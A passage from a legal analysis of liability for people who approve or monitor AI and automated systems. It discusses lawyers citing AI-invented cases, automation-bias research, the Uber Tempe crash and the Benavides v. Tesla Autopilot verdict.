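In the auditor's case, the Taskforce assumes that no human could practically review every transaction. It therefore accepts that careful professional work may sometimes depend on a machine because no human could approve each item. A&O Shearman is less comfortable with the general idea, since the choice between adequate tools is normally left to the professional's judgement. It reads the radiologist example as suggesting that liability will arise only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome.

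None of this obliges a doctor to obey a system that is more accurate than she is on average. She can tell little from its average accuracy about why it reached its answer for this patient, and she may know something that it does not, such as an old injury that looks like a tumour. But she needs a reason to override it. Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who use chatbots record why they used the tool, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A note of why they disagreed would be at least as useful, because a claimant's lawyer will look for the disagreement if the system was right.

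### Lawyers who file invented cases

Many early rulings on people who approved AI output concern lawyers, partly because opponents can easily discover that a cited case does not exist. The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two referrals. The court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research, or relies on a colleague's AI research, must check the results against an authoritative source before using them professionally. It compared this duty with a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work. The court was enforcing lawyers' duties to the court, and no client was claiming damages, but this standard is still likely to influence negligence claims because it describes what a competent lawyer does with AI research.

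In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases in a claim for emergency housing. She denied using AI for her research. In the High Court's view, either she had invented the cases deliberately or her denial was untrue. An earlier judge had ordered her to pay £2,000 towards the council's wasted costs, and had ordered the same of the law centre that instructed her.

When the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases, the barrister drafted a reply describing the errors as cosmetic. The supervising solicitor at the law centre told his paralegal to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send it. The High Court referred him to his regulator but found that the paralegal was not at fault in any way, because she had passed every matter to him or the barrister and had followed his instructions.

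The law centre had no practice of checking barristers' citations, and the earlier judge thought the whole legal team, including the solicitors, was responsible for getting them right. But when the High Court referred the solicitor, it singled out how he responded to the council's letters and whether he had satisfied himself that the barrister was competent. Until the letters arrived, he was relying on a specialist, as solicitors often do. He then knew exactly which five cases to look for, and anyone can search the National Archives' database for free. He therefore had much more power to prevent further harm when he approved a reply without checking them.

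In the other case, a solicitor filed a witness statement containing legal research by his own client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a bank and had used public AI tools. Of the 45 citations the court listed from the case, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not realised this but still referred him to his regulator for failing to make a basic check. It did not refer a barrister who had seen the documents and advised against the application, noting that he had not put the material before the court. Having the final say did matter here, although there was also a dispute about exactly what the barrister had advised.

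In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which concerned two immigration cases from November 2025, the Upper Tribunal applied the same approach more strictly. A solicitor had let his brother, a junior caseworker, draft a claim that contained false citations. The solicitor said that another colleague had completed the claim form and signed it in his name. The tribunal held him responsible for the claim's accuracy and said that it made no difference whether a trainee or ChatGPT had introduced the errors. It also said that a supervisor who misses false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who makes the same mistake in his own work, because the supervisor has also failed to help a junior lawyer develop. That reason applies only when the junior is human, so it doesn't justify treating someone who approves a chatbot's draft more harshly than someone who wrote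 the draft herself.

Both courts could reasonably be strict because checking a citation is unusually easy. The lawyer can see every citation, look each one up and remove the false ones before filing, usually with days to spare. For a careful lawyer, all four chances are therefore close to 1. She does have to use an independent source. The High Court describes the American case *Mata v Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer whose citations nobody could find asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases. When the Upper Tribunal asked Google's AI slightly different questions about one non-existent case, it was given several different panels of judges as having decided the case.

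A radiologist has no equivalent database for checking whether a shadow is a tumour, and may learn the answer only months later. A rule that the approver must verify everything is fair for citations, but it would be much harsher if a court applied it to scans, credit risks or long pieces of code.

### Does reviewing a text make someone its publisher?

Approving an AI system's output can also expose a person to liability for defamation. A claimant must show that the defendant published the damaging statement. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce originally asked whether the creator of an AI system was a "primary" publisher, who creates material, or a "secondary" one, who passes it on. Mishcon de Reya reports that in its final Statement, the Taskforce instead asks whether a party participated in or authorised the publication. A party is more likely to meet that test if it manually reviews the output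 before publication, or deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

The reasoning about negligent misstatement, where a claimant loses money by relying on false information, is similar. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's view that a provider may be less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly presents the output as AI-generated and disclaims any review. A company reading both passages could conclude that it would be safer not to review the output.

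The worry that liability will discourage review is realistic, and lawmakers have faced it before. In *Stratton Oakmont v Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of a user's message, partly because the service moderated its message boards. An earlier federal decision had protected a competitor that did not review what it carried. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, partly to stop the law from penalising services for moderating.

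It is weaker for an English news site, however. A site that uses AI to write and publish articles is likely to count as a publisher under the business-use factor whether or not anyone reads them first. Slaughter and May considers liability for such "robo-journalism" straightforward. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which covers the January 2026 draft, the defences of honest opinion and publication in the public interest are also unlikely to be available if nobody reviewed the output. The public-interest defence requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest, and it is hard to see who held that belief if nobody read it. An editor's review will also catch some false statements before they can harm anyone.

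The disincentive is stronger for companies that might otherwise have no role in publication, such as the developer of a general-purpose model that spot-checks answers to improve them. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, stress that who counts as the publisher depends heavily on the facts, across a range from commercial publishers to model developers. A sensible court could distinguish between an editor who must approve an article before it is published and an engineer who only reads a sample of old answers. The Taskforce's wording, as the law firms report it, leaves room for that distinction because it refers to review *before publication*.

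### How well approvers catch errors

A court judging an approver needs some idea of what reasonable people notice. Laboratory studies suggest that even skilled approvers accept a fair number of wrong answers because of what psychologists call automation bias.

*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang et al., 2023) measured automation bias in 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on 200 scans, both with and without AI help. This crossover design let the researchers compare assisted and unassisted answers and see where the AI had misled clinicians. Accuracy rose from about 87% to about 96% with the AI, but automation bias accounted for nearly half of the remaining errors and affected clinicians at every level of expertise. The system was a narrow image classifier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current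 models.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors trained in using AI into two groups and gave both groups six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For one group, they deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Doctors in that group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% in the group with correct advice. The errors lowered their scores even though they had been trained in using AI and could ignore the recommendations.

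These results should make a court cautious about inferring carelessness from a missed error. They don't show that the approver is useless, since Wang's clinicians did much better with the AI than without it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. This doesn't mean that adding AI made the humans worse, because a pair can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the human alone. But performance fell in the studies where the AI was better than the human and rose where it was not, which casts doubt on the assumption that adding a human to a good system must make its decisions safer.

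Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean advertising a human in the loop to make a system look safe without showing what the human contributes. A nominal approver can also bring legal advantages because some data protection safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions, although human involvement must be meaningful for a decision to fall outside those safeguards.

People who approve an AI agent's actions have a harder job than someone reading a scan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user has to pursue her own goal while also judging the agent's plan, its tools and the possible side effects of each step. The agent produces this material faster than she can read it and keeps asking for permission. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts,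 such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that an agent will do what its plan describes.

Data from real use fits this account but doesn't prove it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approve about 93% of its permission requests. Such a high rate can be sensible, because most requests may well be harmless. Measuring how well users review would require knowing how many of the bad requests they approved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in.

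Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the work wears down the skills it requires. They draw on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators of highly automated systems lose practice and are then least prepared when they have to take over. Under the *Bolam* test, an individual radiologist who has lost her skill is still liable if she falls below her profession's standard. But if most radiologists lose the same skill and routinely accept the machine's reading, a responsible body of opinion may come to support doing so, which would lower the standard. A court could then use *Bolitho* to reject the practice as illogical, but it would need evidence that a better form of review was possible.

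Proving that automation bias affected a particular decision is also difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that for many decisions it is hard or impossible to establish what the correct, unbiased outcome would have been. Wang's team had each scan read under both conditions, but a court sees only one approval and can't observe what the pharmacist would have decided without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier add that organisational conditions, as well as the system's design, contribute to the bias. An overly trusting approver may have been responding to her workload, which will often be easier to prove than her state of mind.

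### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor met the standard of care, though in England a judge nearly always decides such claims alone. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied only what participants learned about AI.

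| AI's role in the case | Against the radiologist, brain bleed | Against the radiologist, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist gave the same wrong reading in every version of the case. She had little or no added protection when the AI had made the same mistake, since the differences from the versions without AI were too small to be reliable. Her position was considerably worse when the AI had been right.

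Some of that difference is defensible. If a system flags a bleed, it has warned the radiologist, much as the council's letters warned the solicitor in *Ayinde*, and a careful person looks again. But the strength of the warning depends on how often the system raises false alarms. When Bernstein and colleagues told some participants that the system's alarms were often wrong, the share finding against the radiologist in the brain-bleed case fell to about half. A jury that hears only that the AI caught the bleed is judging her with hindsight and without knowing the false-alarm rate, which she would have needed to weigh the alarm.

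If real juries behave the same way, a radiologist has a reason to accept every positive finding, even those she believes are wrong. Patients would then have more unnecessary scans and biopsies, and the hospital would lose the independent judgement it was paying her for. The experiment used short written cases without cross-examination or jury deliberation, so the percentages won't predict a verdict, but they give defence lawyers a good reason to put the false-alarm rate in evidence.

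### When approval is only a signature

It is fair to hold an approver liable for an error if a reasonably careful person in her position would probably have caught it, and she missed it because she took less care. This applies to a pharmacist who approves a prescription for a baby whose weight is recorded as 40 kg, and to a lawyer who cites a case in a filing without looking it up. In practice the baby's family would usually sue the hospital, which is liable for its employees' negligence, but their claim would still depend on what the pharmacist should have done.

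The payments clerk who has 7.2 seconds for each invoice is in a different position when she approves one on which a fraudster has changed the bank details. Her approval shows only that the payment was put in front of her. To prove that it meant more, a claimant would need evidence of what was on her screen, how long she had and how often careful reviewers catch this kind of fraud. If careful reviewers rarely catch it, the claim against her should fail.

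An approver who knows that she can't review properly can reduce her risk of blame by telling someone with the power to fix the problem. The paralegal in *Ayinde* had little power over what her office sent to the council, and she avoided blame by passing the problem to people who did. The clerk could similarly tell the finance director that nobody can check an invoice in seven seconds. It would then be much harder to blame her for continuing as instructed, and much easier to question why the director changed nothing. If she says nothing for a year while watching errors go through, a court might reasonably find her silence careless even though her individual approvals were not.

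Signing can also create liability when other people take the signature as confirmation that the signer has checked the work. The Upper Tribunal reports that its claim form now requires a lawyer to confirm that every cited authority exists, can be found at the citation given and supports the point for which she cites it. A lawyer who signs without checking has made a false statement to the tribunal, whatever her workload. The same reasoning could apply to a surveyor who signs an AI-written valuation for a bank. If the bank reasonably relies on the signature as confirmation that a surveyor has reviewed the valuation, he can't defend himself by proving that he had no time to read it, because he knew he hadn't reviewed it and could have declined to sign.

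## Liability of the person who monitors and can step in

A claimant usually sues a monitor for doing nothing, whereas someone who approves a bad decision has done something that a court can examine. English and American courts are reluctant to hold people liable for inaction. A visitor who notices an infusion pump running too fast generally has no legal duty to stop it, but the pharmacist watching thirty pumps does, because stopping them is her job and the patients depend on her to do it. Most disputes about monitors therefore concern what a careful person in the role would have noticed and whether she could have acted in time.

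### The duty to keep looking

American courts dealt with liability for supervising automated systems long before AI. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal court in Ohio held the government liable after a US Army plane flying on automatic pilot collided in mid-air with a small private plane. The court said that the duty of those in charge of a plane under robot control to "keep a proper and constant lookout is unavoidable". The autopilot could hold a course, but only the pilots could see other aircraft, and they had the controls in front of them.

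Courts have treated drivers similarly. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey court rejected a motorist's attempt to blame his speeding on cruise control. English law is also strict about what it expects of drivers. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, although she couldn't yet meet it. (Britain and Germany now have special rules for automated vehicles.)

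The pilots in *Brouse* had an advantage over many people who monitor modern systems, because nobody would have expected a 1940s autopilot to avoid another plane. A modern driver-assistance system avoids most collisions, and people watch a machine less closely when it is usually right.

### How well people watch, and how fast they take over

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer moving round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the jumps.

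Experience with a system doesn't necessarily make people better at monitoring it. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Warnings that escalated because a driver hadn't responded fell by 64% between the first week and the last. The institute concluded that the drivers had learned the timing of the warnings and could respond just before the system did anything more serious, rather than that they had become more attentive.

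Drivers who are watching the road can also fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to avoid an obstacle, and 28% of the drivers hit it even though they were looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it. Under the four-part test, they noticed the obstacle but misjudged what the car would do.

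Drivers also need time to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 45 mph travels nearly 180 feet in that time. The averages in individual studies ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds, and drivers holding a phone or tablet were slower. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a simulator and gave them no reason to hurry, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. These figures may understate the time drivers need, because someone can grab the wheel before she understands what is happening.

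Most of this research also measures the delay after a warning, but a real system may not give one. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that a Tesla struck and killed Johna Story on an Arizona highway in 2023 as she helped direct traffic around earlier crashes caused by sun glare. The car was using Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still needs a supervising driver. The US road safety regulator then reviewed other crashes in poor visibility and found cases in which the system failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver too late to react. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms.

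Under *Nettleship*, a court would probably hold a driver to the usual standard even if automation makes it hard to concentrate. That is defensible on a public road, because pedestrians haven't agreed to the experiment and a driver who can't concentrate can switch the system off. An employee whose whole job is to watch the system has less choice. The research on concentration helps her more if the court also considers who designed the job, as the court should have done after the best-known death involving an automated test car.

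### The Tempe crash, second by second

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone in the driver's seat as a human on the loop, meaning her job was to watch the road and the system and take over if necessary.

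The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor detects her; system classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
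| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Calculates that she is partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds that it can no longer steer around her; starts a one-second delay before braking | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; begins to slow the car and sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
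| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms, and it relied on the operator to act during that second. But the car sounded no alert until the delay was over.

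The NTSB found that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another device. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones, and its findings of probable cause don't determine legal liability.

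### What happened to the operator and to Uber

In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The prosecutor's decision on Uber had come much earlier. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 she wrote that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, and she recommended that the police obtain expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night.

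Within two weeks of the crash, Uber resolved a civil claim over Herzberg's death through a confidential settlement with her husband and daughter, so the claim in some academic papers that Uber escaped all liability is too strong. A settlement isn't a finding of fault, and no court ruled that Uber had been negligent. But the criminal decision didn't determine whether the family's claim would have succeeded, because a prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the family would have faced.

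### Who could have prevented Herzberg's death

Vasquez's power to prevent the death depended on her job, which was to watch the road. If she had only been there to respond to alerts, she could have done almost nothing, because the alert came a fifth of a second before impact. At 45 mph, a driver who reacts in a second and a half and brakes hard needs about 200 feet to stop, a distance the car covers in three seconds. To stop in time, Vasquez had to start reacting about three seconds before impact, and she was looking down at that moment.

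A careful operator would have had a good chance of noticing Herzberg, who was crossing a lit road in front of the car, and would easily have known to brake. Vasquez had full authority to take over and working controls in front of her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Vasquez's chance of doing so was lower than an ordinary driver's, because after many uneventful hours she might have waited to see whether the car would brake, but it was still high enough to make her inattention a legal fault.

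Uber's power to prevent the death came earlier and was spread over many decisions. It had the authority to change nearly everything about the test:

- It had removed the second employee from its test cars about five months earlier, leaving one person to monitor both the road and the system.
- It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
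- It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

Uber had months to act, and it had warnings. According to *The Information*, a technology news site, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives five days before the crash to say that the cars were regularly having accidents and that some operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. Only Uber's judgement is seriously open to argument, because there was an engineering reason to switch off Volvo's braking, which was that the two systems might interfere with each other. But after the crash Uber ended the one-second delay, left Volvo's braking on and put two people in each car again, so these measures were clearly practical.

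A court could have found both Vasquez and Uber at fault, because Vasquez was better able to save Herzberg in the last six seconds and Uber had for months been better able to prevent this kind of death.

### Does Tempe fit the "moral crumple zone"?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can wrongly blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. She compares the nearest human to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors,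 although the automation had helped create the situation.

The Tempe crash fits this description only partly. Vasquez had a good chance of preventing the death but was watching something else, so it wasn't wrong to blame her. She would be a much better example if she had been watching the road and had braked half a second late because she expected the car to brake. So would an operator whom Uber had told to respond only to alerts.

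The concept works better as a description of how the authorities divided the consequences. Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime, while the company that had designed her job settled privately. Part of the reason is that a criminal court must decide whether each defendant is guilty and can't divide a conviction according to each one's share of the fault. Prosecutors also find it easier to prove a crime against someone on video than against a company whose fault is spread over several departments.

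Drawing on Elish, Chiodo and colleagues also warn that a potentially faulty system may stay in use because a human has taken the blame for it. That didn't happen at Uber, which suspended its tests and changed the system before resuming them. The NTSB's investigation probably helped, because it examined the company as closely as the operator. After a workplace accident with no public investigation, the employer might settle the claim, dismiss the monitor and change nothing else.

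### *Benavides v. Tesla*: the facts

The Herzberg family settled, so no jury decided how to divide responsibility between a monitor and the company behind the system. A federal jury in Miami made that decision in 2025 for a different crash. Judge Beth Bloom had set out the evidence in the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent most of the case to trial.

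On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, which it limited to 45 mph on that type of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The car kept steering and displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

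While the driver was looking down, the Tesla detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed a visual alert. The Tesla drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

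McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which at 62 mph is about 11 seconds. He also knew that the car wasn't self-driving and that it was his job to react to stop signs. An expert for the claimants agreed that in the last five seconds McGee had been better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

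Tesla had been in a better position to act earlier. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. These "strikeouts" were meant to last for the rest of a drive, but he had found he could pull over, put the car in park and switch Autopilot back on. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all of this, but the company did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

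### The defect and warning theories

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla under strict product liability, so they did not have to prove that it had been careless. Florida courts consider whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its risks, or both. The claimants relied on three alleged design defects:

- Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the system. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee switch it on anyway.
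- The car judged a driver's attention by the force of his hands on the steering wheel. McGee had a hand on the wheel while he was looking at the floor. Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, said that a system that monitored his face would have detected the problem faster.
- The car did not brake for hazards outside its lane, even when its sensors had detected them.

The claimants also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. They said the name "Autopilot" suggested more than the system could do, and that the manual was hard to find on the car's touchscreen. McGee had never read the manual, which would normally defeat such a claim in Florida. Judge Bloom let the claim go ahead since a jury could find that he had not read it because it was hard to find. She also noted that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention the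 risk of injury or death. She rejected a claim of faulty manufacture because nothing suggested that this car differed from the intended design.

### Does the driver's duty relieve the manufacturer?

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone had caused the crash. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that he had overridden the car's safety features and that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It added that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Tesla's lawyers also relied on guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers that makes the driver of a car with this level of automation responsible for monitoring the road and deciding when to use each feature.

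The claimants didn't deny that McGee was at fault, but argued that Tesla could foresee his carelessness because Autopilot encouraged it, and that a manufacturer must guard against foreseeable carelessness. They cited the US road safety regulator, which had found that Autopilot combined weak safeguards on its use with a high degree of control over the car. As early as 2017, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

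Judge Bloom held that McGee's duty didn't remove Tesla's, since a defendant's conduct need not be the main cause of an injury. She also distinguished knowing who is responsible from knowing what a machine can do. A juror could reasonably see McGee as a ship's captain who accepted responsibility for the voyage but believed his first mate could take over for a moment. Everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous, but the jury had to decide whether it was equally obvious that Autopilot would fail to prevent this crash.

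Her reasoning about duty is persuasive. If the supervisor's responsibility excluded everyone else's, a manufacturer could avoid liability by writing "the driver must pay attention" in a manual, and would have much less legal incentive to make supervision work.

Causation is the weaker part of the claimants' case. Drivers dropped phones before Autopilot existed, and people run that stop sign in ordinary cars. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have been using his phone without Autopilot, and that no study showed Autopilot users reaching for dropped objects more often. Keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. But the claimants only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor. The 23 strikeouts are probably the best evidence for that, because they show that McGee kept relying on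 the system and that the lockout did not change his behaviour. Cummings thought the software remedy from Tesla's later recall would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot by the day of the crash.

Tesla's argument about 2019 technology is strong for automatic braking but weaker for the other two defects. General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, so such a restriction was technically possible even if it wasn't common practice.

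The US Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that holding Tesla liable on the claimants' theory would discourage features that save lives. The claimants said that the car needed restrictions based on the road and a camera watching the driver because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. The Chamber therefore argues that Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance at all. It adds that extra safeguards have drawbacks; for example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for hazards that don't exist and cause the car behind to hit it.

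The concern about braking is a good reason not to require every possible safeguard. The wider argument assumes that Autopilot only made the car safer. If it also made drivers less attentive, it created a risk that an ordinary car doesn't have, and expecting the manufacturer to deal with that risk doesn't penalize innovation. Which effect was larger is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a straight highway and a rural road that ends at a stop sign.

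### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury found Tesla liable and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee wasn't a defendant at the trial because he had already settled with the claimants. The jury valued the compensatory damages at $129 million, and Tesla owed only its own share:

| | Angulo | Benavides's estate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $70 million | $59 million | $129 million |
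| McGee's 67% | $46.9 million | $39.53 million | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $23.1 million | $19.47 million | $42.57 million |

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. This brought the judgment against Tesla to $242.57 million. The electric vehicle news site Electrek reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

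The jury largely accepted Tesla's argument that the driver was to blame, although the 67/33 split is sometimes read as a defeat for that argument. Tesla still had to pay because the victims had done nothing wrong. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% to blame would recover nothing. The same design and the same share of fault could therefore cost Tesla $42.57 million or nothing, depending on who was hurt. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking.

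### The February 2026 ruling and the appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. Among other things, it complained that the jury had awarded Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million, and that Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars had distracted the jury from the car in question. She refused in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she concluded the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside.

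Tesla appealed both the finding of liability and the punitive damages to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). The appeal was at the briefing stage in July 2026, when the Chamber and other groups filed briefs supporting Tesla.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a much higher standard than for a product defect. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, stresses that the jury heard only strict-liability claims and made no specific findings about how blameworthy Tesla was. It also relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The claimants' best answer is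 probably the strikeout record, since knowing that a particular customer has repeatedly misused a system is different from knowing that some customers will.

Even if punitive damages are available, the amount may be too high. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages, and the parties disagree about which figure to multiply. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber argues for Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million and the whole judgment to $170.28 million. It also argues that the US Constitution may allow no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, which would reduce the judgment to $85.14 million.

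None of these reductions would affect the finding that Tesla shared responsibility with a driver who had admitted that watching the road was his job. A reversal on liability could, but its effect on later claims would depend on the court's reason. If the Eleventh Circuit held that the experts' evidence on causation was too speculative, later claimants could offer better evidence, such as studies of how drivers behave after months with the same system. A ruling that an inattentive driver is the only legal cause of such a crash would be much harder to overcome, however poorly the manufacturer had designed the driver's role.

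## Negligent supervision by those in command

In *Benavides*, the jury held Tesla partly responsible because of design choices it had made long before the driver dropped his phone. An organisation that uses AI also decides in advance which system to buy, who will watch it, how to train that person and when to switch the system off. The clinical director in the hospital example made such choices months before the overdose. The baby's family would normally sue the hospital rather than the director, because she acted on its behalf and it can afford to pay. They would claim that the hospital itself was at fault, which is separate from its liability without fault for the pharmacist's mistakes.

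### Fault in supervising people

Section 7.05 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* sets out the rule on negligent supervision. It also requires an organisation that has a special relationship with someone, such as a hospital with its patient, to take reasonable care over the risk that its staff will harm that person.

Section 317 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) deals with employees who do harm outside the scope of their jobs. The employer must take reasonable care to stop such an employee from deliberately harming people or exposing them to an unreasonable risk of bodily harm, but only if all of these conditions hold:

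- The employee is on the employer's premises, on premises he may enter only because of his job, or using the employer's equipment.
- The employer knows, or has reason to know, that it can control him.
- The employer knows, or should know, that it needs to control him and has an opportunity to do so.

The last two conditions resemble the test of the power to prevent harm, since they cover authority, information and time. An English court reached a similar result in *Hudson v Ridge Manufacturing* (1957). An employee had tripped up his colleagues for fun for almost four years, despite repeated reprimands, and eventually injured a disabled man. The judge held the employer liable for failing to stop him, by dismissing him if necessary.

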